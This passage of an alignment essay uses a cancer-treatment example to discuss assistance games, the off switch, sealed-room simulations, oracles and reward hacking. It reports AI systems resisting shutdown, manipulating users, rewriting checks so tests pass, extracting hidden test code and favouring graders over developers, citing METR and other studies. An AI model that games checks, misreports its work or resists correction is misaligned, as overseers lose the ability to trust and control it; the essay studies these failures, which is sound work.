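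People also make mistakes. If the doctor gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the system at even odds still does better by asking. The system that is 95% sure does better by ignoring her once her error rate exceeds about 2.6%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

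Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan proceed, and π′ is its slope. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the plan's true value. The second is what the robot would lose if her corrections were random events, like lightning.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible makes it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for a system with billions of drug combinations.

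### Patients who want different things

Nearly every patient would reject E and F, but patients would disagree about many real decisions in cancer care, because a treatment that lengthens life may also make it much worse. The weight on survival, which is 15 in r2, should therefore differ between patients.

Thomsen, Trigui and colleagues (2026), in *Living longer or living better*, surveyed 202 survivors of head and neck cancer. Of these, 53.0% put quality of life first, 21.8% put longer life first, and 25.2% had no clear preference. Among patients over 70, 63.3% put quality first. The participants were in aftercare and mostly free of tumours, so people still deciding on treatment might answer differently. However, the link with age also appears in a review of 30 studies by Shrestha, Martin and colleagues (2019), *Quality of life versus length of life considerations in cancer patients*.

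These figures allow a rough estimate of the value of asking a patient. A system that gave everyone the gentler treatment would fail the 21.8% who wanted longer life. If each mismatch loses 10 points, and patients without a preference lose nothing either way, a question that reveals the patient's preference saves an average of up to 2.2 points per patient. Asking still helps as long as the system misunderstands fewer than about 29% of the patients with a clear preference.

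Asking the doctor what a patient wants is a poor substitute for asking the patient. In a Dutch trial, Koot, Ottevanger and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a patient decision aid on shared decision making*, compared the answers of 57 thyroid cancer patients with their doctors' guesses. The doctors guessed 39 answers correctly on whether the patient would always accept a life-prolonging treatment, whatever the side effects, and 32 on whether the patient would refuse one whose complications prevented a normal life. Assuming that every patient held the majority view would have given 36 correct answers on each. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.32 for the first question and 0.03 for the second. The sample is small, but all these doctors had just had five hours of training in making decisions jointly with patients.

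Doctors have similar trouble judging whether a patient wants to know the risk of dying within a year, which is a simpler matter. In a larger survey, *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, they judged correctly in 285 of 518 cases, or 55%. The kappa was 0.07, which means their judgments matched patients' preferences only slightly more often than expected by chance.

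Health professionals' own preferences would also mislead the system. de Araujo Toloi, Critchi and colleagues (2015), in *Living better or living longer?*, found that 87.2% of health professionals, mostly nurses and other staff rather than doctors, put quality of life first, compared with 45.8% of patients. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 44% of patients and 17% of care providers chose 16 weeks of life with moderate side effects over 8 weeks with mild ones. If only the time and the side effects matter, anyone who makes that choice values a week with moderate side effects at more than half a week with mild ones. A system that learned this trade-off from the staff would get it wrong for many of the patients. Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, found that clinicians and patients chose different treatments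 for metastatic pancreatic cancer in 37% of cases.

No fixed correction would solve this, because the gap between patients' and doctors' preferences does not always run the same way. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023), a review of 37 studies, found that patients generally accepted more risk, or less benefit, than doctors did. But in one study of endometrial cancer, patients wanted chemotherapy added to radiotherapy only if it raised five-year survival by 10 percentage points, while 5 points was enough for doctors. In a study of rectal cancer, patients would accept a five-year survival chance as low as 60% to avoid major surgery, whereas doctors required 75%.

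A medical AI on a ward also serves several people at once. A patient may want to go home while her daughter wants every possible treatment. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that people with different goals may mislead the robot to get the outcome they prefer, and that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply. They study a case where people first choose for themselves and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. People have less reason to exaggerate in this case, because doing so means making a worse choice for themselves in the first stage.

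### Learning from people who make mistakes

Every inference so far depends on an assumption about how people err. If the system had assumed that doctors choose standard chemotherapy out of habit, whatever their goal, it would have learned nothing from the doctor's choice for the allergic patient. Likewise, a patient who refuses chemotherapy might value her remaining months at home, or she might want to live as long as possible but be terrified of needles. Her refusal fits both explanations, which require opposite responses.

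*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the difficulty formally. In an assistance game, what the robot learns from a person's action depends on her entire policy, meaning what she would have done in every other situation. If a doctor vetoes everything unfamiliar, the robot can't learn from her veto whether a new drug is good.

Direct questions help, but patients' answers can conflict. Of Thomsen's 202 patients, 123 mostly or completely agreed that they would accept a treatment that was difficult to bear for even a one percent better chance of living longer. 133 agreed that they would choose a treatment that emphasised quality of life if it was doubtful whether a burdensome one would extend their lives, so at least 54 agreed with both statements. Those patients may have had a reasonable goal in mind, but a system that took each answer as an exact statement of a goal would have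 trouble finding one that fits both.

The usual assumption is that people make errors at random and make fewer when more is at stake. The inverse reward design and off-switch papers both use versions of this assumption and call it simple. It poorly describes a systematic bias, such as the staff's leaning towards quality of life. A system that treated that leaning as random noise would become more confident in the wrong goal as it watched more doctors.

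### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky objects that uncertainty is only a temporary reason to obey. A system that is unsure what people want, and believes that they know, may let them switch it off. But it would do better to stay on, learn what they want by watching them, and then pursue it without them. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer, a problem he calls *fully updated deference*. In the off-switch example, asking the doctor is worth only 0.0035 points once the system is 99.9% sure of r1. A capable system might also foresee that it will become confident, and resist being switched off now so that it can act on its conclusion later.

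One attempted fix is to make the system believe that it cannot learn the true goal by watching people. But then it would also learn nothing from seeing them reach for the off switch, so it would have no reason to let them use it. The system averages over any uncertainty that no evidence can remove, and then acts as if it had a fixed goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. In their game the off switch is the robot's only source of information about U, and they concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide what to do.

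In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander explains the dispute with the example of an AI that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so people can correct it only on that point.

Plan F has the same structure. A system that considers only r1 and r2 expects F to beat standard chemotherapy whichever is right. When the doctor tries to stop it, neither candidate can explain why, so the system has to conclude that she is making a mistake. It gains nothing by asking her, and if she ever makes mistakes, it does better by not asking. More observation won't help, because the correct explanation is neither r1 nor r2.

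Defenders of the approach reply that a system that has learned what people want does not need to defer to them, just as a doctor who understands her patient's wishes does not keep asking. It may be unreasonable to demand that a rational system always let people overrule it, however much it knows. If r3 is among the candidates and the system has a reasonable model of human error, the doctor's objection to F is strong evidence for r3, and the system drops the plan for the right reason.

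This is a good answer where its conditions hold. Uncertainty about goals can correct mistakes that the designers allowed for, but it protects much less against mistakes they didn't allow for, such as unknowingly choosing the wrong candidate goals or error model. People want an off switch mainly for that case, and that is when the system is most likely to dismiss their objections.

### Where the candidates come from

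For a long time, researchers could test assistance games only with short lists of goals. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. The paper's own assistant helps a person build structures in the video game Minecraft, where there are about 10^400 possible goals. That is too many to list, so the goals have to share a structure that the assistant can reason about. A patient's goals for her remaining life have much less obvious structure than a building made of blocks.

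*AssistanceZero* also proposes training language models with assistance games. The user's wishes would be the hidden θ, and the model could ask a clarifying question, which would be useful when the answer is likely to change what it does next. Training a model to produce answers that people immediately approve of gives it less incentive to ask.

Language models might also supply the missing candidates. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can easily suggest that a cancer patient would like to eat, talk and go home, and one such candidate was enough to exclude F. Its suggestions would mostly reflect what patients typically want, so it would still have to ask this patient whether she prefers more time or better time. It also might not act on the goal it had described.

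## Treating a simulated patient and handing over only the plan

A system that treats real patients may kill someone before its designers discover what they left out of its goal. In his 2015 post *AI, cure this fake person’s fake cancer!*, Stuart Armstrong proposes giving the AI a patient who exists only in a computer model. The AI looks for a way to cure her, then people study its method and decide whether any of it is suitable for real patients.

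### The sealed room

Armstrong imagines an extremely detailed model of a sealed room where a person with advanced cancer has enough food, drink, air and entertainment for a month. The room also contains programmable surgical tools, equipment for mixing chemicals and a loudspeaker, all of which the AI controls by sending commands into the model.

The AI's goal refers only to what happens in this room. The designers define "alive and not having cancer" as well as they can, and the AI looks for commands that leave the simulated person in that state. Its secondary goal is to report what it did. The first attempt will probably kill her in a way the definition fails to rule out, so the designers tighten it, perhaps add more tools, and run the model again. Armstrong thinks a few rounds are likely to produce a cure that meets their approximate requirements. If people cannot adapt it to real patients,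 they can vary the cancer and require one method that works on every version.

In this example, the AI must choose whichever of the six plans leaves the fewest cancer cells in a patient who counts as alive. At first, the program counts her as alive unless a heart monitor shows a flat line. Plan E dissolves her along with the electrodes, so the monitor shows no flat line and she counts as alive with no cancer cells. The designers find the bed empty and change the test to require living tissue with a blood supply. The AI then chooses plan F, because what remains of the patient on life support meets that test. In the third round, the designers require her to walk, eat and talk at the end of the month. E and F fail, so the AI chooses D, which leaves the fewest cancer cells of the four remaining plans.

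The same patching goes wrong on a real ward, but in the simulation each loophole just means running the program again. The designers need only recognise plan F when they see the AI carry it out, rather than foresee it. Armstrong considers this a major advantage, because people are better at understanding mistakes afterwards than at getting everything right in advance.

The test can only show what happens within the month. Suppose the simulated patient is allergic to the new drug, and the extra deaths from very intensive chemotherapy come after the first month. The AI picks C over B because C leaves fewer cancer cells, and the designers see a patient who can walk, eat and talk. They would have to run the simulation for a year to learn that B keeps more patients alive.

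### Giving the AI no stake in the outside world

A locked laboratory or a computer without a network connection restrains an AI that may still want something outside, so safety depends on the barrier holding. Armstrong's AI should want nothing outside, because the world its goal describes ends at the walls of the room. He therefore expects it to put no traps in its report for its readers. For the same reason, it must not care how later versions of itself perform. He suggests resetting it after each run or making it discount later results steeply.

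One reader doubted that designers could cut the room off so completely. People outside keep giving the simulated patients cancer, so the AI might decide that the only real cure is to take over the outside world and stop them. A reply repeated that the goal should refer only to the model and that designers should reset the AI between runs. The next comment compared the medical AI to one whose goal is to win an online shooting game. That goal also refers only to the game, but the AI could win by finding out who its opponents are and using their private lives to upset them over the chat.

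Another commenter answered that the AI would receive a fixed description of the room, and its model of the world would contain nothing else. It would not be connected to a program that somebody else was running. Finding a treatment would then be an enormous mathematical problem, like factoring a large number or finding the shortest path through a maze. Existing planning programs already work this way, and their calculations do not include who set the problem.

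This is a good defence of a planner, but it rules out an AI that learns about the world for itself. One critic objected that an AI that can't correct an inaccurate model isn't very good and would never invent a new tool. Defenders replied that it could still invent plenty using the laws of physics, including a molecule that kills the cancer or tiny robots that seek out its cells. One suggested pausing the simulation whenever it reached conditions that known science doesn't cover, so that people could do the experiment and add the result.

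The last comment in the discussion accepts the design for a program that only searches through possible states of the room. But a self-improving AI would form its own models of the room, and somebody would have to prove that none of them included anything outside it. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, drew a similar distinction in a comment on Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If people have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid from the earlier example, they can safely give an AI the mathematics. An AI that has to work out the physics itself might find an unintended way to influence the world.

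Armstrong had reworked his own proposal by then. In *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* (2016), the AI considers two hypotheses. H1 is that its model of the virtual world is entirely correct, and H2 is that random bits sometimes flip, which from outside would mean that the real world is interfering with the program. The AI also has a button that shuts everything down. If we weight the two hypotheses by their probabilities, it maximises

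r^T × [P(H1) × u + P(H2) × 2]

Here u is the AI's score for the task, between 0 and 1, T is the step at which it presses the button, and r is a discount factor slightly below 1. Under H2 the AI gets 2 points whatever it achieves, so if it is sure of interference, it presses the button immediately.

The formula can let the AI keep working even when it thinks interference is more likely than not. Suppose finishing the treatment would raise u from 0 to 1, and the delay would reduce the total by 10%. If p is the probability of H2, pressing now yields 2p and finishing first yields 0.9(1 + p). The AI therefore keeps working until it thinks interference is about 82% probable. Armstrong writes that the definition could probably be improved. He also describes an earlier version that failed, in which the AI knew about the real world but kept that knowledge out of its calculations. Its reasoning held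 only while nobody modified it, so it had a reason to stop people from modifying it.

### How accurate the simulated patient can be

Armstrong writes that the room would require at least whole-brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how far away that is. Researchers have mapped the wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, but no method has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while resolving single spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send. Some simulations approach the scale of a human brain, but they simplify the biology. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

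A language model that plays a patient is no substitute for an emulation of one. Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. Similarly, a language model playing a cancer patient might report feeling better after plan D even though it has no simulated body for the drug to act on.

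Models of tumours have advanced further. Pash, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Digital Twins with Quantified Uncertainty for Patient-Specific Decision Making in Oncology*, built *digital twins* of brain tumours, meaning models that they fitted to individual patients' scans. The core equation is

∂c/∂t = ∇·(D∇c) + κc(1 − c) + f

where c is the fraction of the tissue at each point that is tumour, D is how readily the tumour spreads, κ is how fast it grows, and f is the effect of treatment. A radiation dose z leaves a fraction exp(−αz − βz²) of the tumour alive, where α and β describe how sensitive the tissue is. Fitting the model took a median of 14.2 hours per patient on four nodes of a supercomputer.

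To test the twins, Pash and colleagues held back each patient's last scan and predicted it from the earlier ones. The predictions generally matched the tumour's shape and total cell content well, but they call the model "far from a perfect match with reality". For one patient, it predicted an almost complete remission by the second visit, which did not happen. They attribute this partly to assuming that everyone responds to treatment in the same way. A system that searches such a model for the best treatment will tend to pick one whose benefit the model overestimates, because the overestimate raises that treatment's score.

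A worse problem for Armstrong's purpose is that these equations model only the tumour. An AI told to minimise c would raise the radiation dose as far as the equipment allowed, since more radiation always leaves less tumour in the model. This is plan E again, but the designers could not discover it by watching the simulation, because it would not show the patient dying. They would have to know beforehand that the dose was lethal and set a limit themselves. The detect-and-tighten cycle needs a model of the rest of her body, and *digital twin* is a misleading name for a model of the tumour alone. The name is common in cancer research, and *TumorTwin* (2025), a software framework for building these models, includes an example fitted to scans of a breast cancer.

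Armstrong says that how to run his scheme in a worse model is, in general, an unsolved problem. He suggests asking the AI for a broad category of strategies instead of the single best one. His later post describes a more modest use that needs no simulated person. People give the AI a library of possible drugs and the details of a site on a protein, and it lists the drugs most likely to bind there. If they test the top thousand, they will probably either find one that works or learn that their model of how molecules interact is bad. This could help find plan D, but it wouldn't show that D is safe for a patient.

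### Whether the simulated patient could suffer

If the simulation is accurate enough, the patient might feel what the AI does to her. One reader told Armstrong that if the simulation was conscious, he had designed a torture chamber. Armstrong admitted he hadn't considered this, but replied that cancer was only the first example he thought of, that safer ones surely existed, and that the patient might die painfully but would be very unlikely to suffer deliberate torture. He also knew people who might be willing to undergo this if it cured cancer worldwide. The critic conceded that "torture" was a loose word, but pointed out that an AI without instructions to use anaesthetic would cause long periods of intense pain.

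The cycle makes this objection more serious because the designers expect to kill the simulated patient at least once and then start again. The claim that mistakes in the model kill no one assumes that her life does not count. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) sets out the general argument against building conscious systems, which is that anything engineered to have unpleasant experiences already has the critical ingredient of suffering. The designers also could not easily check whether the simulated patient is conscious. *AI and Consciousness* argues that people will build thousands or millions of disputably conscious AI systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious.

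The same critic mentioned making the patient brain-dead, but did not find the idea very comforting. It would also spoil the experiment, because a brain-dead patient cannot walk, eat or talk after any treatment, so the test that excluded plan F would exclude plan D as well. Armstrong, for a different reason, wanted the simulated person to be obedient and not very clever. The AI would then have no need to manipulate her and could not use her to build another intelligence inside the room. In his 2016 post, he goes further and advises against putting human-like minds in the model at all. But without a mind in the model, nobody could tell whether a treatment damages the patient's ability to think.

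### What reviewers can detect in a plan

Reviewers can easily catch plans E and F, since the report would describe a dissolved body or a set of removed organs. The designers can also have the program record whether the patient died, without making her survival part of the goal. Armstrong recommends a similar approach to the danger that the AI might create another intelligence in the room. Forbidding this in the goal gives the AI a reason to look for a way around the wording, but it has no reason to evade the question if people only ask afterwards whether it happened.

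A second effect behind the first is much harder to find. In the 2016 post, Armstrong imagines an AI that must cure the flu and designs a virus that rewires people's DNA. In tests, people become almost immune, so the designers release it. A few years later the virus kills everyone, which also eliminates the flu. The reviewers had correctly worked out how the virus gave immunity but missed its second way of ending the flu. Armstrong concludes that reviewers have to establish that a solution works *only* in the way they understand. He adds that this gets harder as the model becomes more realistic, although a realistic model is also the most likely to yield a usable cure.

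Repeated review creates a further problem, because the designers keep going until they approve a plan. Suppose nine in ten of the AI's plans have a hidden fatal flaw, and the designers catch 95% of the flawed plans and approve every good one. In each round they have a 10% chance of approving a good plan and a 4.5% chance of approving a flawed one, so 31% of the plans they eventually approve are fatal. If only one plan in a hundred is good, the figure is 83%. Armstrong warns that too much testing and changing turns human approval into an unsafe optimisation process of its own.

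He also says that good behaviour in the room doesn't justify letting the AI act outside it. An AI that settles on plan D does so because the tests in the room excluded E and F. If the hospital put it in charge of a real patient and told it to minimise her cancer cells, it would choose E again.

### An AI that only gives advice

In a simpler proposal without a simulated patient, the AI recommends a treatment for a real patient, and doctors still decide whether to use it. Researchers call an AI that only answers questions an *oracle*. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) explains that an oracle can influence the world only through the person who uses it.

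That person may be easy to influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, expect most oracles to have a reason to manipulate their users through their answers. The AI in the sealed room has no such reason, because nothing its readers do can change its score, but an oracle whose goal concerns real patients or real predictions can gain from its readers' actions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that isolating a badly aligned AI as an oracle offers little guarantee of safety.

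An oracle can do harm even when its only goal is to make predictions that come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the danger of self-fulfilling prophecies. The oracle might announce, for example, that a patient will die within a month. If her doctors believed this and stopped treatment, their decision would make the prediction come true.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two remedies. Their *counterfactual oracle* chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. A separate mechanism occasionally hides the answer from the users, and the oracle is designed to be accurate on those occasions. Its forecast for the patient would then describe what happens if her doctors carry on without seeing it. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can send only a small amount of information, which leaves little room for manipulation. Three bits are enough to name one of the six plans but not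 to describe a new drug, so this oracle could recommend plan D only if somebody had already invented it.

Medical researchers have tested a similar system, though for diagnosis rather than for inventing treatments. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's medical AI, AMIE, that interviews patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice. It writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor then reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

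In 60 simulated cases with actors as patients, the AI outperformed a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restrictions. Its proposals also led to better final decisions after supervising doctors reviewed them. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the setup does not match existing practice and probably understates what clinicians can do.

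One of the AI's notes from the study did not mention that the patient might need to be admitted to hospital. A doctor can check each statement in a note against the transcript, but has to know from experience what the note should have included. The study's evaluators could count the omission as a fault because medicine already has a standard of care for such patients. A new drug such as plan D has no such standard, so reviewers would have to rely on tests in patients. Even tests can miss a rare danger. If the drug kills one patient in a thousand, a trial that gives it to a hundred people has about a 90% chance of ending with no deaths from it.

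## Whether a system that understands the goal would still take the shortcut

Hospitals need these safeguards only if the system might choose plan E, and many people doubt that it would. Finding plan D takes deep medical knowledge, and a system with that knowledge must also know that a cure leaves the patient alive.

### The sceptics' case

The doubt is hard to dismiss because Plans D and E draw on the same knowledge. Designing a selective drug requires predicting what each candidate molecule does to the heart, the liver and the bone marrow. A system that can predict this can also predict what acid does. It has probably also read the medical literature, nearly all of which assumes that the patient should survive.

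*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) develops this argument at length. The nanny is an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip. Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it proposes something that would make us doubt a person's sanity. He quotes Bill Hibbard's earlier objection to a Yudkowsky scenario in which an AI trained to recognise smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Hibbard replied that this AI would be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

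Loosemore's main argument is that no coherent AI could treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that its reasoning can fail. An advanced AI will know this, because its concepts are vague at the edges, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short. Suppose the engineers tell it that the drip is the result of a design error. The scenario works only if the AI answers that it doesn't care. Loosemore calls the assumption behind that answer the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He even predicts that an AI built on this doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

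Loosemore blames the assumption on one type of design, a logical machine with explicit goal statements and a utility function. He prefers a network of many small elements that settle together into a state satisfying as many weak constraints as possible. No single statement contains the goal of such a system, so an error in one statement can't do as much damage. According to Loosemore, the world's roughly seven billion people are working examples of this second type, while no logical machine has human abilities.

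The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly argued that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. Matthew Barnett, who has worked on forecasting AI progress, adds evidence that Loosemore did not have in 2014. Language models now work out what a person wants from an ordinary request and mostly do it. He says that these models do what people intend as well as understand it, which many people had expected to be hard to achieve.

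### Knowing what people meant

Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI, summed up the opposing view as "the genie knows, but doesn't care." An AI that understands what people want could use that understanding to behave well only if its designers have already given it a reason to. A planner that minimises N(p) might know medical ethics thoroughly and predict that the nurses will object to the acid, but it would not count their objections against the plan, because N(p) has no term for them.

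Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until events score well on a function that the user defines. The user, whose mother is in a burning building, has a button to press if he regrets the result. The function gives a hugely negative value to any future where he presses it. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him before he can press it, so this future scores very well.

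The pump has no mind, so a sceptic can reply that a machine with understanding would behave differently. Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes, answers that the AI's code makes its decisions, and that people wrongly imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the code and overrules the programmers' mistakes. Designers could add code that checks the original code against their intentions, which Yudkowsky considers an extremely good idea. But he warns that if the AI has to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code, it might do best by rewiring their brains.

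Loosemore asks why an AI that must check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. The answer depends on how the designers write the check. If the rule is that the AI must get permission before it acts, it needs permission to rewire anyone, and Loosemore is right. If approval is a quantity to maximise, as in Yudkowsky's example, the AI has a reason to get it by any means.

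The argument about infallibility has a similar gap. An AI that chooses plan E has made no mistake about the facts. It can agree with the engineers that they wrote the wrong objective and still rank the plans by it. It would also have no reason to redesign itself as Loosemore predicts, because if it also valued the patient's survival, it would choose plan D, which ranks lower by its present objective.

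A reader of Loosemore's post on the forum LessWrong objected that the scenarios are only examples of possible failures, which nobody could list in full. The reader granted that Loosemore was also making a deeper argument, that some designs tend to be careful in general.

Loosemore's claim about design holds up better than his claim about infallibility. Bensinger's reply is most convincing for a machine that maximises a function somebody wrote down. A language model is a large network with no such function and no readable goal statements, which makes it much closer to Loosemore's second type than to his first. Whether it would act on what it knows depends on the inclinations it acquired in training.

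### An instruction in words and a reward in training

A doctor might type "Reduce the number of cancer cells" to a model that has already been trained. The model then interprets the sentence using what it has learned about doctors, patients and cancer. In this case, sceptics have good reason to doubt that it would take the shortcut. A doctor would be astonished if a good language model suggested acid, and such a model doesn't behave much like a planner that reads the words as a formula.

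The same goal can also be a reward, a number that developers use to adjust the model during training. The model does not have to read or interpret this number. After each attempt, the training algorithm makes behaviour more likely if it scored well and less likely if it scored badly.

Training on the cell score can lead a model to kill patients even if it almost never proposes doing so at first. Leaving plan F aside, suppose a model initially proposes the drug for 5% of patients, acid for one in a million, and chemotherapy or no treatment for the rest. Each round of training multiplies the probability of every plan by e^u, where u is the cell score −log10(N + 1), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After three rounds, the model gives the drug to 99% of patients and appears successful. After six, it gives acid to 77% of them, and after ten, to nearly everyone. This can happen even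 if the model knows throughout that acid kills, because the update rule uses only the score.

In practice, training reinforces only the plans a model tries, whereas this calculation gives every plan its share of the training, however rare. If the model tried 10,000 plans at its starting rates, the chance of it trying acid even once would be about 1%. Understanding the goal can therefore help prevent the shortcut indirectly, because a model that starts out doing what people mean will rarely try it.

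A capable model can reason about how its work will be scored and deliberately look for the shortcut. Its understanding then makes the shortcut easier to find.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells the case of a simpler medical system that took a shortcut without reasoning about its goal. The program was trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, but it learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. It had no concept of pneumonia. Modern language models do, so their shortcuts are better evidence of whether a system that understands its goal would still take one.

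### Cheating on tests

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where a computer can score the work automatically. Reward hacking there means passing the tests without writing the requested program. For example, a model might write the expected answers into its code or alter the tests.

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, varied the wording of a programming task and counted how often reward hacking occurred. Rogero reproduces the results.

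| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help researchers to combat Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All the figures are multiples of 5%, so each could come from as few as twenty attempts, in which case 70% and 80% differ by only two attempts. The table therefore can't show that any wording helped or hurt, but it does show that plain requests for honest work were far from enough to prevent cheating. The Alzheimer's prompt is the closest to the medical case because it gives the model a medical reason to do the job properly, and the model still cheated in most attempts.

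Rates this high do not appear in every experiment. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week effort to repeat METR's findings on its research-engineering tasks. In one set of ten runs, seven looked like genuine attempts at the task.

Some models' written reasoning makes it hard to believe that they cheat because they misunderstand the task, an explanation that would leave the sceptics' argument intact. Rogero quotes notes that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one, the model plans to make a checking function always return "true", and in another, it decides to skip the real work with the words "Let's hack." Models have also broken instructions against cheating while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning. In such cases the model understands the task and acts against that understanding, as Bensinger said a machine could.

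In other cases, it is less clear whether the model understood the goal. On one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of the reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often present an exploit as a legitimate solution. Some may actually interpret the assignment as passing the test. This confusion is more likely in programming than in medicine, because programmers often do want code that passes a test, but no doctor wants to reduce cancer cells by killing the patient.

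The clearest recent case is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested before its release. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than a hundred programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate.

METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it still had to pass. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

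| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. A hospital that evaluated its system only by the number of cancer cells remaining would be scoring it as in the bottom row, and would rate a system that dissolves patients as the most capable.

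METR warns that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. It also worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Other models have behaved like Sol. According to Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one test. An AI auditor used by the software company Cursor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that in 63% of the successful ones, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Sources disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often, but Rogero finds that their methods have become more sophisticated.

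MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published Rogero's report, so the report comes from one side of the dispute. Most of its findings come from others, though, including the companies whose models misbehaved.

### Setting the grader against the user

We can't tell what a model is trying to do from a high rate of cheating alone. It might have learned a few bad habits, such as skipping difficult tests, without ever considering who scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested whose wishes a model follows when it knows that the wishes conflict.

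The researchers first had to give the model a belief about its grader, the system that scores its work. They did this by training it further on invented articles, papers and textbooks written as if the belief were true, because models can't be relied on to accept such a claim in a prompt. The early experiments used harmless matters of style, such as whether Python code builds a list with an ordinary loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension.

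One copy of the model learned that graders reward comprehensions and that OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between them:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is the feature, G_f means the grader prefers it, and D_¬f means the developer prefers its opposite. The rate is how often the feature appears in the model's programs relative to its opposite. If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. Reading about comprehensions might make a model use them more regardless of who prefers them, but that would affect both copies, so the effect largely cancels out.

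Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run aimed at capabilities. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, even when users or developers explicitly wanted the opposite. The gap stayed small when neither of the conflicting parties was the grader. More training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than simply more obedient.

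The same method also worked on honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then cannot finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. An early version of the model behaved much the same whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task. In the late version, honesty depended heavily on which of these the model believed.

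To check the measure, the researchers tested it on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking had a gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model had learned reward hacking less thoroughly, and its gap changed far less.

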